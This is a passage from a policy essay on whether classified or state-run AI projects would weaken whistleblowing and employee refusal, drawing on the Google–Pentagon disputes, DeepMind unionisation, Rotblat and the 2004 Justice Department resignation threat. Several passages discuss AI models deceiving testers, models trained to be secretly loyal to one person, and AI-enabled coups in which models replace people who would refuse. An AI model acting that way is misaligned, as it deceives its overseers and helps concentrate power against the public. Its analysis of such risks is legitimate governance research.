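Trump had also dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, in February 2025. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit after an appeals court allowed the removal. At the Pentagon, Hegseth announced changes to the military's complaints system that September and promised "no more anonymous complaints".

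Some inspectors general still make findings against powerful people. In December 2025 the Pentagon's acting inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending sensitive details of air strikes from his own phone through the messaging app Signal. Hegseth kept his job, so the case gives little reason to expect consequences for a cabinet member who has the president's support.

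A complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, shows how long the route to Congress can take. An intelligence official filed it in May 2025, and the acting inspector general did not find the main allegation credible. The official could still go to the committees, but needed instructions from Gabbard's office on how to share such secret material. Congressional leaders did not see the complaint until February 2026. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and denied causing the delay. With a similar delay, a lab researcher's complaint about a launch a few weeks away would reach Congress only after the launch.

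### The researcher's lawful routes

When a lab sells a model for classified use, a problem that an employee finds at headquarters remains unclassified. She can report it to her managers, the lab's compliance team, the California attorney general or a federal authority, though SB 53 protects her only if the risk is large enough or the lab has broken that law. A colleague who sees the model fail on the military's network can instead tell a cleared manager, the contract's responsible official or the Pentagon's inspector general. If the customer is an ordinary military command, he may eventually get a jury trial over retaliation. If it is an intelligence agency, he probably can't, because of the exception for those agencies.

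An employee of a vetted company keeps the same state and federal routes for her own research. The government's reviewers are an obvious federal authority to approach, and they may already have the model. If part of her evidence comes from the NSA's secret test, she has to separate that part from the rest before writing to California. She should also ask the agency before deciding that a paragraph is unclassified.

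An employee doing classified research can't practically take a complaint about it to the attorney general. She can go to a cleared manager, an inspector general or, where the rules allow, a congressional committee. Her protection depends on the lab's contract. She would have the stronger contractor rights if the lab were working for the Energy Department or the Army, but only remedies inside the executive branch if it were working for the NSA. She may not know which agency the project is for when she joins it.

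An employee at a contractor-run government laboratory under the Energy Department could use that department's inspector general and the law for civilian contractors. The department's rules also protect contractors' employees who, after asking their employer to correct a danger, refuse work because they reasonably fear it will seriously injure members of the public. This could help her refuse to run a dangerous test, though a reasonable fear of serious injury would be harder to prove for a future cyberattack than for a faulty reactor.

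If a lab employee joined a government project, her rights would depend on which agency the president and Congress put it in. In an ordinary civilian agency, the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect her, and she could take a classified report to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. She might even have a right to tell a journalist about an unclassified danger, as Chambers did, provided no statute specifically forbade it. In an intelligence agency, she would have no such right to go to the press and no ordinary hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board.

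None of these recipients has a general power to halt the launch while they consider her report. An inspector general can investigate and recommend, and a committee can put pressure on officials. Under the 1998 act, a credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days, if the project counts as an intelligence activity and everyone meets the deadline. That would be too late for the researcher, whose launch is one week away, unless someone in charge chose to wait.

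## Letters, refusals and resignations: whether withdrawing labour still works

Lab employees can also pressure a company by refusing to work for it. A lab needs people to train, test and repair its models, so losing key staff could delay a launch that no inspector general or committee has the power to stop.

A threat to withdraw labour has force under four conditions. The staff must be hard to replace. They must be able to act together, since a large company can carry on after a few departures. They must be able to explain their objections, so that managers know what would keep them and outsiders know what is wrong. They must also have other jobs to go to, because few people will risk a job they can't afford to lose.

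Staff pressure on a company is indirect. Nolan (2026), reporting on the union campaign at Google DeepMind, quotes someone who thinks staff succeed by making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. The company weighs that trouble against the consequences of disappointing its customer, and both can change.

### Google in 2018 and 2026

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google became a contractor. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work in 2018 and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. A protest letter quoted by Fortune (2018) warned of a "dangerous alliance" between one country's military and companies that held sensitive data on people worldwide. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that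 violated international norms.

The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project without Google. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Palantir now sells the system, and the military has used it together with Anthropic's Claude to select targets in the conflict with Iran. In February 2025 Google also removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

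By then staff had already lost some disputes. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported. The same year, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military.

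In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on secret networks, so refusing the work was the only way to be sure of avoiding harm. About 20 signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents who gave their names. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

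According to The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. The agreement states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks this wording has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Google said it remained committed to these limits.

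| Condition | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | Engineers were scarce across the industry | Layoffs had weakened most engineers, though leading AI researchers were still scarce |
| Able to act together | About 4,000 signed | More than 600 signed, after Google had closed many internal mailing lists |
| Able to explain themselves | They could name the project and describe its purpose | They learned the terms from the press and could not see how the Pentagon would use the models |
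| Somewhere else to go | Many technology companies were hiring | Rival labs wanted researchers, but most had accepted similar terms |

The drop in signatures is even larger relative to Google's workforce, which had roughly doubled. Some of the drop reflects what the company had learned from Maven. An engineer who resigned over Maven says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google afterwards shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand names, but that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the agreement because Google never announced it internally.

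Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it gave up one contract. By April 2026 the government had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits, and Google's main competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Staff now had less power and the company had more to lose by giving in to them, so the two cases are not enough to tell which change mattered more.

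Nearly all the protesters of 2026 did unclassified work, so they could sign letters and talk to reporters as freely as the Maven protesters had in 2018. But secrecy weakened their case, because they could only imagine the uses they were objecting to, while the Maven protesters could point to drone footage.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner, a former safety researcher at DeepMind, describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) how he tried for two months to stop the agreement. He assumed that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, because its AI work depended on a few people it could hardly replace. He therefore focused on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

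Turner thought a small group had another advantage. If several senior people threatened to leave, Google could offer each a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. A few might accept, and the others would then doubt that their leaving could change anything.

Turner still wanted Dean to know that he had support. He noted which colleagues had put a heart on his messages in an internal channel, approached them privately, and gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. He also spent his holidays drafting 25 pages of contract terms, under which a review body would advise on military contracts and staff would learn when executives overruled it. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft. Turner never received their assessment, and Google signed without any binding limits.

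The campaign had some effect. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, since the company had pulled out of Maven and might do so again. Eight years after the 2018 employee protests, Google still hadn't regained some of the Pentagon's trust. But managers know that this history also gives the Pentagon a reason to prefer labs whose staff cause less trouble.

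Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave, and infers from its weak terms that he never made the threat. Dean may have argued in private and lost. He did leave in August, along with other prominent researchers. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links the upheaval to problems with DeepMind's models and to exhausted staff. Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Google lost one of the people it most needed, but without a stated demand it had no reason to change the contract.

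### What the resignations changed

Turner left in June, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In July, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the agreement.

Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori, who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement. She combined sick leave and holiday in what she called a personal sick-out. She later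 decided that petitions had not been enough, saying "We should have gone on strike this year" in an interview relayed by HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

Google kept the agreement but relaxed its ban on criticism. Kirsch says he challenged the lifetime clause through a formal protected disclosure in September, but nothing changed. Nine days after he and Liguori made it public in October, Google promised not to enforce it against people who left, according to IBTimes UK. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December Google was also considering amending existing contracts.

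Google gave up little in that concession. It dropped a clause that British courts might not have enforced, which ended an embarrassing story without upsetting a customer or losing revenue. The Pentagon agreement was worth far more to the company than the clause.

The outcome at OpenAI was a little more encouraging for objectors. After the company accepted Pentagon work in February, staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Because customers also objected, it is hard to say how much employees would have achieved alone.

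### The demand for a right to refuse

DeepMind staff in London want union recognition because they see it as more dependable than petitions. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at the lab voted to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, they want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also want each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

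An individual right to refuse would protect a conscientious engineer but might not stop the work she objected to. If she declined to work on a military project, her manager could assign a willing colleague. The right would slow the project only if many people used it, or if she had skills that nobody else on the team had. Managers would also learn early how many people objected.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff thought the company treated the talks as a formality. On 12 November, their two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).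 Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn says the union would represent 1,200 employees.

Winning the ballot would not settle the argument about military work. The law requires an employer to bargain with a newly recognised union over pay, hours and holidays, and Google argues that it has no duty to bargain over anything else. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that the union could still embarrass the company and make it less willing to invest in Britain. Google is also free to agree to more than the law requires.

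Organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop work likely to improve Gemini significantly. British law protects a strike mainly when the dispute concerns terms and conditions of employment or how work is allocated. A strike for an individual right to refuse assignments might qualify. One meant only to end the Pentagon agreement could look like a political protest, which would expose the union to a lawsuit and make the strikers easier to dismiss.

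Collective refusal would be hardest in a project run by a government agency. Federal employees commit a crime if they strike. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who had walked out, and the government barred them from returning to their jobs for years. AI researchers would be harder to replace than the controllers were, so a president might hesitate to dismiss them, but organisers would still be asking colleagues to risk prosecution as well as their careers.

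### Protests about the pace of development

Other employees protested against the speed of AI development itself. In July 2026 lab staff backed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. He lost equity by leaving before it had vested, so readers had more reason to believe he meant what he said.

Both protests relied on opinions that staff at unclassified labs may express in public, subject to their contracts. The signatories did not need an agency to review their words first, and they could ask anyone in the company to join them. Coxon could discuss his reasons with reporters and answer sceptics.

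Later in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Hassabis supported him. The timing does not show that employees had persuaded either man. Staff have an easier task than Turner had when their leaders already half believe in what they are asking for, and a chief executive may welcome a protest that lets him tell competitors and governments that his own researchers are worried.

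If Coxon had done classified research, he could still have said he feared the technology, but not what he had seen in a secret model. A sceptic could then have dismissed his warning as an opinion anyone might hold.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos in 1944 with the British scientists working on the atomic bomb. He had accepted the work because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds before the United States used the bomb.

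Rotblat wrote in a 1985 essay that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to return to Britain, join the air force and parachute into Poland to give the Soviet Union the bomb's secrets. He says he showed that most of it was invented. The authorities let him leave on condition that he told none of his colleagues why. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. The story was easy to believe because he really was worried about her.

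Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944 met only one of the four conditions: he had a university post in Liverpool to return to. The project could manage without him, he acted alone, and he could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard that he missed his wife, and not that he thought the main reason for building the bomb had gone.

Rotblat doubted that others would have followed him if they had known why he left. He thought most of his colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use their work, and that some of those with doubts feared for their careers. Even so, his agreement to keep quiet prevented a discussion that might have changed a few minds, and the army gave up nothing in return. A modern lab could ask for the same silence from a researcher who wanted a good reference.

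### The resignation threat of March 2004

Withdrawing labour has worked at least once inside a secret American programme. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications and records of communications without the usual court orders. He renewed the programme roughly every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful.

For two years the White House let very few Justice Department lawyers know about the programme. One of them, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions supporting it. His successors gained access and found serious mistakes in those opinions. Jack Goldsmith, who headed the office that gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that he could not defend part of the collection.

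The next renewal was due on 11 March 2004. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign in his place. On the evening of 10 March, two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, but he refused too. Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's approval, and Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several other officials prepared to resign.

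Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March and agreed to changes. Within days he narrowed the programme and stopped the bulk collection of internet metadata, which records who contacted whom online. He later wrote that he had thought of 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy left office instead of obeying Richard Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him.

The officials could not have told the public what they objected to, but they did not have to, because Bush already knew their reasons. If the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had all left in an election year, reporters and Congress would also have demanded an explanation. Unlike Rotblat, the officials were hard to replace, acted together, and, as experienced lawyers, could find other work.

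A lab researcher would struggle to repeat this. The White House wanted Comey's signature, whereas most researchers have no formal power over a launch. Few are prominent enough for their unexplained departure to cause a scandal. The officials also supported most of the surveillance and wanted a sounder legal basis for it. Bush could accept that without ending the surveillance, but a researcher who wants to stop a model's launch is asking for much more.

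The success was partial. Collection of internet metadata resumed after a secret court approved it on a different legal basis in July 2004, and the bulk collection of telephone records continued until after Snowden exposed it. Newspapers revealed part of the programme in December 2005, but the public did not learn of the confrontation in detail until Comey testified to the Senate in 2007.

### Whether the government could make staff stay

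The Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment", so researchers could still leave a lab that was working on a priority order, and the lab might then be unable to finish the order. The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude, also supports their right to leave, and American courts do not order employees to stay in a job they want to leave.

Even during the Second World War, Congress never gave the president a general power to direct civilian labour, although Franklin Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944. A president who wanted to stop researchers from leaving an AI project would need much broader powers than the existing Act provides. He or she would more likely rely on generous pay, appeals to patriotism and researchers' fear of losing their careers.

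Military service is an exception. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including OpenAI's then chief product officer. An officer on active duty must obey lawful orders and can't simply quit. If a state project asked its senior researchers to accept commissions, those who accepted would give up some of the freedom that the Defense Production Act leaves them.

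Private contracts can also restrict departures. California will not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. British courts may enforce reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to such agreements for up to a year. A researcher bound by one can still resign in protest, but she may have to wait up to a year to join a competitor while the field advances.

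### Who would agree to join

Objectors can also refuse to join secret work. In 1943 the physicist Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused an invitation to work on the atomic bomb. The project continued without her, and nobody at Los Alamos had to answer her objections.

Something similar could happen at a lab that began classified research. An engineer who objected could decline to apply for a clearance, and her manager could give her unclassified work. She would keep her salary, and the lab would avoid a public resignation. Over time, though, fewer people in the cleared group would have doubts about its purpose, and the sceptics outside it would know less and less about the most powerful models.

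Self-selection would still leave some objectors. Goldsmith and Comey believed in using aggressive surveillance to fight terrorism, but they objected when they thought colleagues had broken the law. Woodruff, who spent his career designing nuclear weapons, objected when he thought colleagues had exaggerated what a weapon could do. People who volunteer for secret AI work might likewise speak up about a model that deceives its testers, and officials might trust them more because they clearly support the work overall. But they would be less likely to ask whether anyone should build the model at all.

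### A project with no rivals

Competition between labs lets an objector find another job in the same field. It also makes her departure more damaging to her employer, because she can take her skills to a rival. Steinhorn reports that attrition is a major worry for DeepMind's managers and that the lab has not laid anyone off in years. Dissatisfied staff can also start a competitor, as Amodei and several former OpenAI colleagues did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

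A single national project would remove most of these choices. A researcher who left could teach or write ordinary software, but no other employer in the country would be doing the same work. Foreign labs might want her, but her duty of secrecy would still apply abroad, and the government would treat a move to a Chinese lab as a serious threat. Her managers would lose her skills but would not have to worry about a competitor gaining them.

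A state programme can have more than one laboratory. Teller left Los Alamos, frustrated by what he saw as slow progress on the hydrogen bomb, and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore in 1952. He succeeded because powerful people also wanted more weapons, faster. A researcher who wanted to slow an AI project down would have trouble finding similar official support.

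The lack of rivals could help objectors. When Google gave up Maven, other contractors took over the work, and in 2026 Google could point out that its competitors had accepted the same terms. If every leading researcher in the country worked for one project and a large group of them refused a task, no other American lab could take it over. The group would still face the argument that China would do it anyway. They would also have to organise under a single employer that controlled their clearances and could see most of their messages to one another at work.

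### When models do the research

All of this depends on labs needing many researchers. The engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that companies now hope AI can replace engineers, and the DeepMind researcher said that shrinking teams had already made internal protest harder. Liguori is more confident about workers' leverage. She told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need constant maintenance, so the companies "cannot afford strikes".

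She is probably right for now about the people who know how to train and repair the largest models, but their position could weaken quickly. If an engineer refuses to run the last stage of training, a manager can already ask a colleague to do it, and may later be able to use a model. Secret projects would have an extra reason to replace the colleague with a model, because an AI system on an approved network can start work without a year's wait for a security investigation.

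Automation may at first make the remaining experts more powerful. If twenty people supervise work that once took two thousand, losing five of them could stop it. Turner's strategy of persuading one indispensable person would then make more sense than a petition. But a project can also screen twenty people closely, pay them enormous sums and choose them for loyalty.

The union's supporters at DeepMind told Steinhorn that this is why staff should organise soon, before companies can claim that researchers, too, are replaceable.

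## Whether a classified project would have weaker checks than a secretive company

If models take over much of the research, the few people who still supervise it will matter more than they do now. Critics of secret AI development argue that classification would weaken those people just as their leaders grew more powerful. Their argument has six steps:

1. An employee's objection works either by informing someone with power over the project or by withdrawing labour that the project cannot easily replace.
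2. Classification reduces the number of people she may lawfully inform.
3. It also raises the price of telling the wrong person or revealing too much.
4. A single national project leaves her without a rival lab to join.
5. Vetting and self-selection leave fewer potential objectors inside.
6. Internal checks therefore weaken, while the people in charge gain more power than the head of any lab has today.

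The last step includes the separate claim that power would become more concentrated, which does not follow from secrecy alone. Critics also need to compare a classified project with a private company that hides its work, since the company may have weak internal checks too.

### Informing people and withdrawing labour

Employees can also influence a company without objecting, when managers drop a plan because they expect staff to resist it. Outsiders rarely hear about such cases. This influence depends on the two that the critics list, telling others and leaving, because managers would have little reason to worry about staff who could do neither.

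Informing the right people or resigning may not change a decision. Oppenheimer and the other scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 reached the right people but were overruled. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, notes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that they then kept working for the programme. Ellsberg thought the only person who had quit over the bomb was his own father, a factory designer who kept his reasons secret. Belfield concludes that scientists give up their power too easily.

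Classification reduces the number of people an employee can lawfully complain to, though a few powerful listeners could be more useful than many weak ones. A cleared official in the right agency might be able to halt a launch, which a journalist can't do. But a journalist can reach everyone who could act, including officials whose colleagues have ignored the complaint. An employee in a secret programme has to pick the right official, and has few others to try if that official does nothing.

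The penalties are also harsher, since the state can prosecute and a company can only sue. Belfield thinks that people also conform because they fear losing their clearance, and the career and influence that go with it. In practice, a researcher would not know exactly what was secret, so to be safe she would also keep quiet about much that the rules allow her to say.

### When the president already knows

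Kokotajlo, the researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its exit agreement, makes a more specific case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will build artificial general intelligence by 2030, and that the builders will keep it secret for months. He guesses that labs already announce new capabilities three to nine months after first having them. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the new model was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

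He expects the White House to be involved because even unscrupulous lab leaders would want its involvement. If they hid the work from the president, an employee who exposed it might alarm him enough to shut it down. They would do better to tell him first and ask for his help in keeping a dangerous technology away from China. When someone later blew the whistle, the president would first think of that person as a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge the complaint, and each outside expert he consulted would be another possible source of leaks.

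The events of March 2004 partly contradict this prediction about how a president would react. Bush knew all about the NSA's surveillance and still gave way, though only when senior officials prepared to resign. If Kokotajlo is right, an employee gains little by informing a president who is already committed, and has to rely on being hard to replace.

Most of Kokotajlo's scenario could happen at a private company with no classified research. A chief executive could brief the president informally and tell the public nothing. His case is therefore strong evidence against secrecy of any kind, but weaker evidence that official classification is worse than corporate secrecy. He does identify a drawback of bringing the government in, which is that the one outside body able to stop the company becomes its partner.

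Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would provoke a race that someone who neglected safety might win. He now believes rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that secrecy will hide the work from American voters but not from Chinese spies, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project before most of Congress did. He would let the public know what the newest models can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in his conclusions.

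### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several. They point out that rival labs have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. Rivals also compete to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research. A government could write checks and balances into a single project, but these would only be policies, which its leaders could abandon more easily than a company could escape competition.

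A single project would also be closer to the government. The president has limited time, so he would be more involved in one project than in each of five. Hadshar and Davidson worry that the project and the state would stop being independent centres of power. They also think it would be easier to train a model to be secretly loyal to one person if fewer independent experts could detect the loyalty.

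They conclude that centralising the work would probably be bad on balance, but stress how unsure they are. They could be wrong if only a single project could protect its model weights, or if regulation failed to stop several labs from racing. They also put the chance of disaster from models with the wrong goals at under 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it. They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

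Their analysis concerns the number of projects, which is a separate question from secrecy. The government could classify research at five competing labs, and a cleared researcher who fell out with one might find a sponsor at another. Rival labs would still become worse at checking each other, because they could not test models they were not allowed to see.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the danger to democracy. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. The paper argues that sufficiently capable models could do these people's work without ever refusing. A leader might then need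 help only from the few insiders who decide whom the models obey.

Those insiders would be lab staff, so their willingness to refuse or to tell someone could become one of the last obstacles to a coup. This is the strongest reason to worry about internal checks in particular. The danger exists in companies as well as state projects, but a chief executive who wanted to seize power would first have to defeat or win over the government, whereas a president misusing a state project would already command the armed forces.

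### Which steps hold under which arrangement

| Arrangement | Fewer lawful listeners | Harsher penalties | No rival employer | Fewer objectors inside | More power at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified sales | Only for the government's use of the model | For the few cleared staff | No | Hardly | Slightly |
| Vetted company | Only for secret tests and intelligence | For staff who see them | No | Depends on what screeners look for | Slightly |
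| Classified research | Yes | Yes | No, if several labs compete | Yes | Depends on how far ahead the secret models are |
| Contractor-run state laboratory | Yes | Yes | Only if there is one laboratory and private labs have closed | Yes | Yes, if no private lab can keep up |
| Government agency project | Yes | Yes | Only if private frontier labs have closed | Yes | Yes, if no private lab can keep up |

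All six steps are true only if the state project has no serious American competitors. A small agency project alongside several private labs would severely restrict its own staff, but a researcher could leave for one of those labs, and the agency's leaders would not have the best models.

Conversely, if a private lab beat all its competitors, its staff would have no rival employer even though nothing had been classified. Hadshar and Davidson think rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, since the market may be large enough to pay for several and competition law discourages monopoly. They also doubt that national security makes a single project inevitable, because the government can get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships.

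Classification could give the researchers who stay more leverage by making them harder to replace. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield describes the most secure government rooms as cramped, windowless and sometimes stuffy, and expects full security of this kind to hurt recruitment and retention badly. If a project struggled to hire, a researcher's threat to leave would carry more weight, though those willing to make one may already have left.

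### Secrecy and Cold War mistakes

Secrecy may also distort what people with access believe. Belfield and Christian Ruhl make a modest version of this claim in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), which is mainly about countries that wrongly think they are in a race and discusses secrecy only briefly. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. The Army and Navy had doubts, but others in the government sidelined them.

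According to Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before he copied the Pentagon Papers, a secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four such missiles, compared with about forty American ones. A declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Either figure shows that the United States was not behind.

Belfield has since put the point more strongly, calling secrecy and compartmentalization a key contributing factor in the missile scare, in an earlier scare over Soviet bombers, and in the Soviet Union's fear that it was falling behind in biological weapons.

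The missile case only partly supports Belfield. The Army and Navy officers who doubted that there was a missile gap had access to secrets and still lost the argument. Before 1961 the main problem was poor intelligence, which an open debate could have questioned but not replaced. Soon after the government knew better, in October 1961, a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, signalled in a speech that the United States was ahead, though the details stayed secret for years. Belfield himself observes that the missile programme did not slow down when the truth came out.

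Ellsberg's account is better evidence of what secrecy does to people. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote. Secret estimates had convinced him and his colleagues that they understood the danger better than outsiders did, and they spent years on a threat that did not exist. Ruhl, commenting on *Are you really in a race?*, suggests that people may trust information more because it is secret, and that this might help explain why some intelligence analysts forecast poorly.

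People at RAND argued bluntly. When Ellsberg ventured an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," and Ellsberg was delighted. Belfield recommends the RAND of the 1950s as a model for keeping debate alive inside a secret AI project. But while its analysts argued fiercely about how to deter a Soviet attack, nearly all of them accepted the same mistaken estimates. A lab could likewise encourage blunt argument among its cleared staff and still have no one among them who doubted the reason for the project.

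Ruhl also warns against hindsight. The scientists who feared a Nazi bomb could have been right, and he thinks they made the correct decision given what they knew. Another reader complained that Belfield had picked cases that suited him. American officials once made the opposite mistake by expecting the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to claim a general pattern.

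For lab staff, the story matters most when a manager cites a foreign rival as the reason to skip a test. If he relies on a secret estimate rather than published research that anyone can check, most of his staff have to take his word for it, and those allowed to read the estimate have a reason to trust it too much.

### Companies keep secrets too

Defenders of a state project can reply that private labs have never offered the openness that critics compare it with. A company can hide a test result without getting an official's approval, marking the document as secret or setting a date for the secrecy to end. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies trade secrecy and copyright as possible obstacles to disclosure, and describes whistleblower protection as only a partial remedy. The public cannot vote out a chief executive, whose legal duties are mainly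 to the company and its shareholders.

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects. He ranks private projects worst on legitimacy, security and safety, and national projects worst on the risks of misuse and of provoking other countries. These rankings are his judgments, since there has been no national frontier project to measure.

The reply is right that companies volunteer little, but it is less convincing about how well their secrecy lasts once an employee decides to break it. OpenAI and Google both backed down over their bans on criticism soon after the terms became public. Both cases concerned terms of employment, which are easier to expose than a model's hidden behaviour because an employee can describe her own contract without revealing a trade secret. But the people who spoke risked losing money, not going to prison.

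### What the state brings

A government project would have inspectors general and congressional committees to investigate it. They could demand documents that a private lab would refuse to show anyone without a court order, though these channels have been unreliable in practice. A cleared worker who lost her access could usually get a hearing, which few private employees get when a manager moves them off a project.

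A state project would also need regular funding from Congress, while a lab that earns billions from customers needs nobody's permission to continue. Congress can use this power as a check only if enough members know what they are paying for. Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he went from vice president to president in April 1945.

Federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, not a particular president. The oath could help an employee refuse an order to use a model against the president's political opponents. It would be less help to the researcher who found that a model hides its willingness to hack, because the Constitution does not settle whether that risk justifies delaying a launch. Contractors' staff do not normally take the oath, so it would be a safeguard mainly in a project run by a government agency.

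The law is also less settled than one might expect from the number of institutions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far current law would protect whistleblowers in a government-led project. Some agencies have dissent channels, through which staff can formally tell senior officials that they disagree with a policy. The State Department has had one since 1971. The Office of Special Counsel considers it "untested" whether whistleblower law protects people who use these channels.

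The largest difference between a company and a state project is that the executive branch can act as an outside check on a company, by investigating it, suing it or no longer buying from it if it behaves badly. If the executive branch ran the lab itself, that job would fall to Congress, the courts and the voters, who would know much less about the work. A state project would therefore have more formal checks than a company but lack one of the most powerful informal ones.

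### Theft would defeat internal checks

An employee can influence only the models her lab controls. If a foreign government or a criminal group steals the weights, she can't persuade the thieves to add a safeguard, delay a release or switch the model off. Anyone who cares about internal checks therefore has a reason to want strong security.

A single state project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and better access to the government's security experts. But Hadshar and Davidson note that it would be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. They add that a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, though they say they are not security experts.

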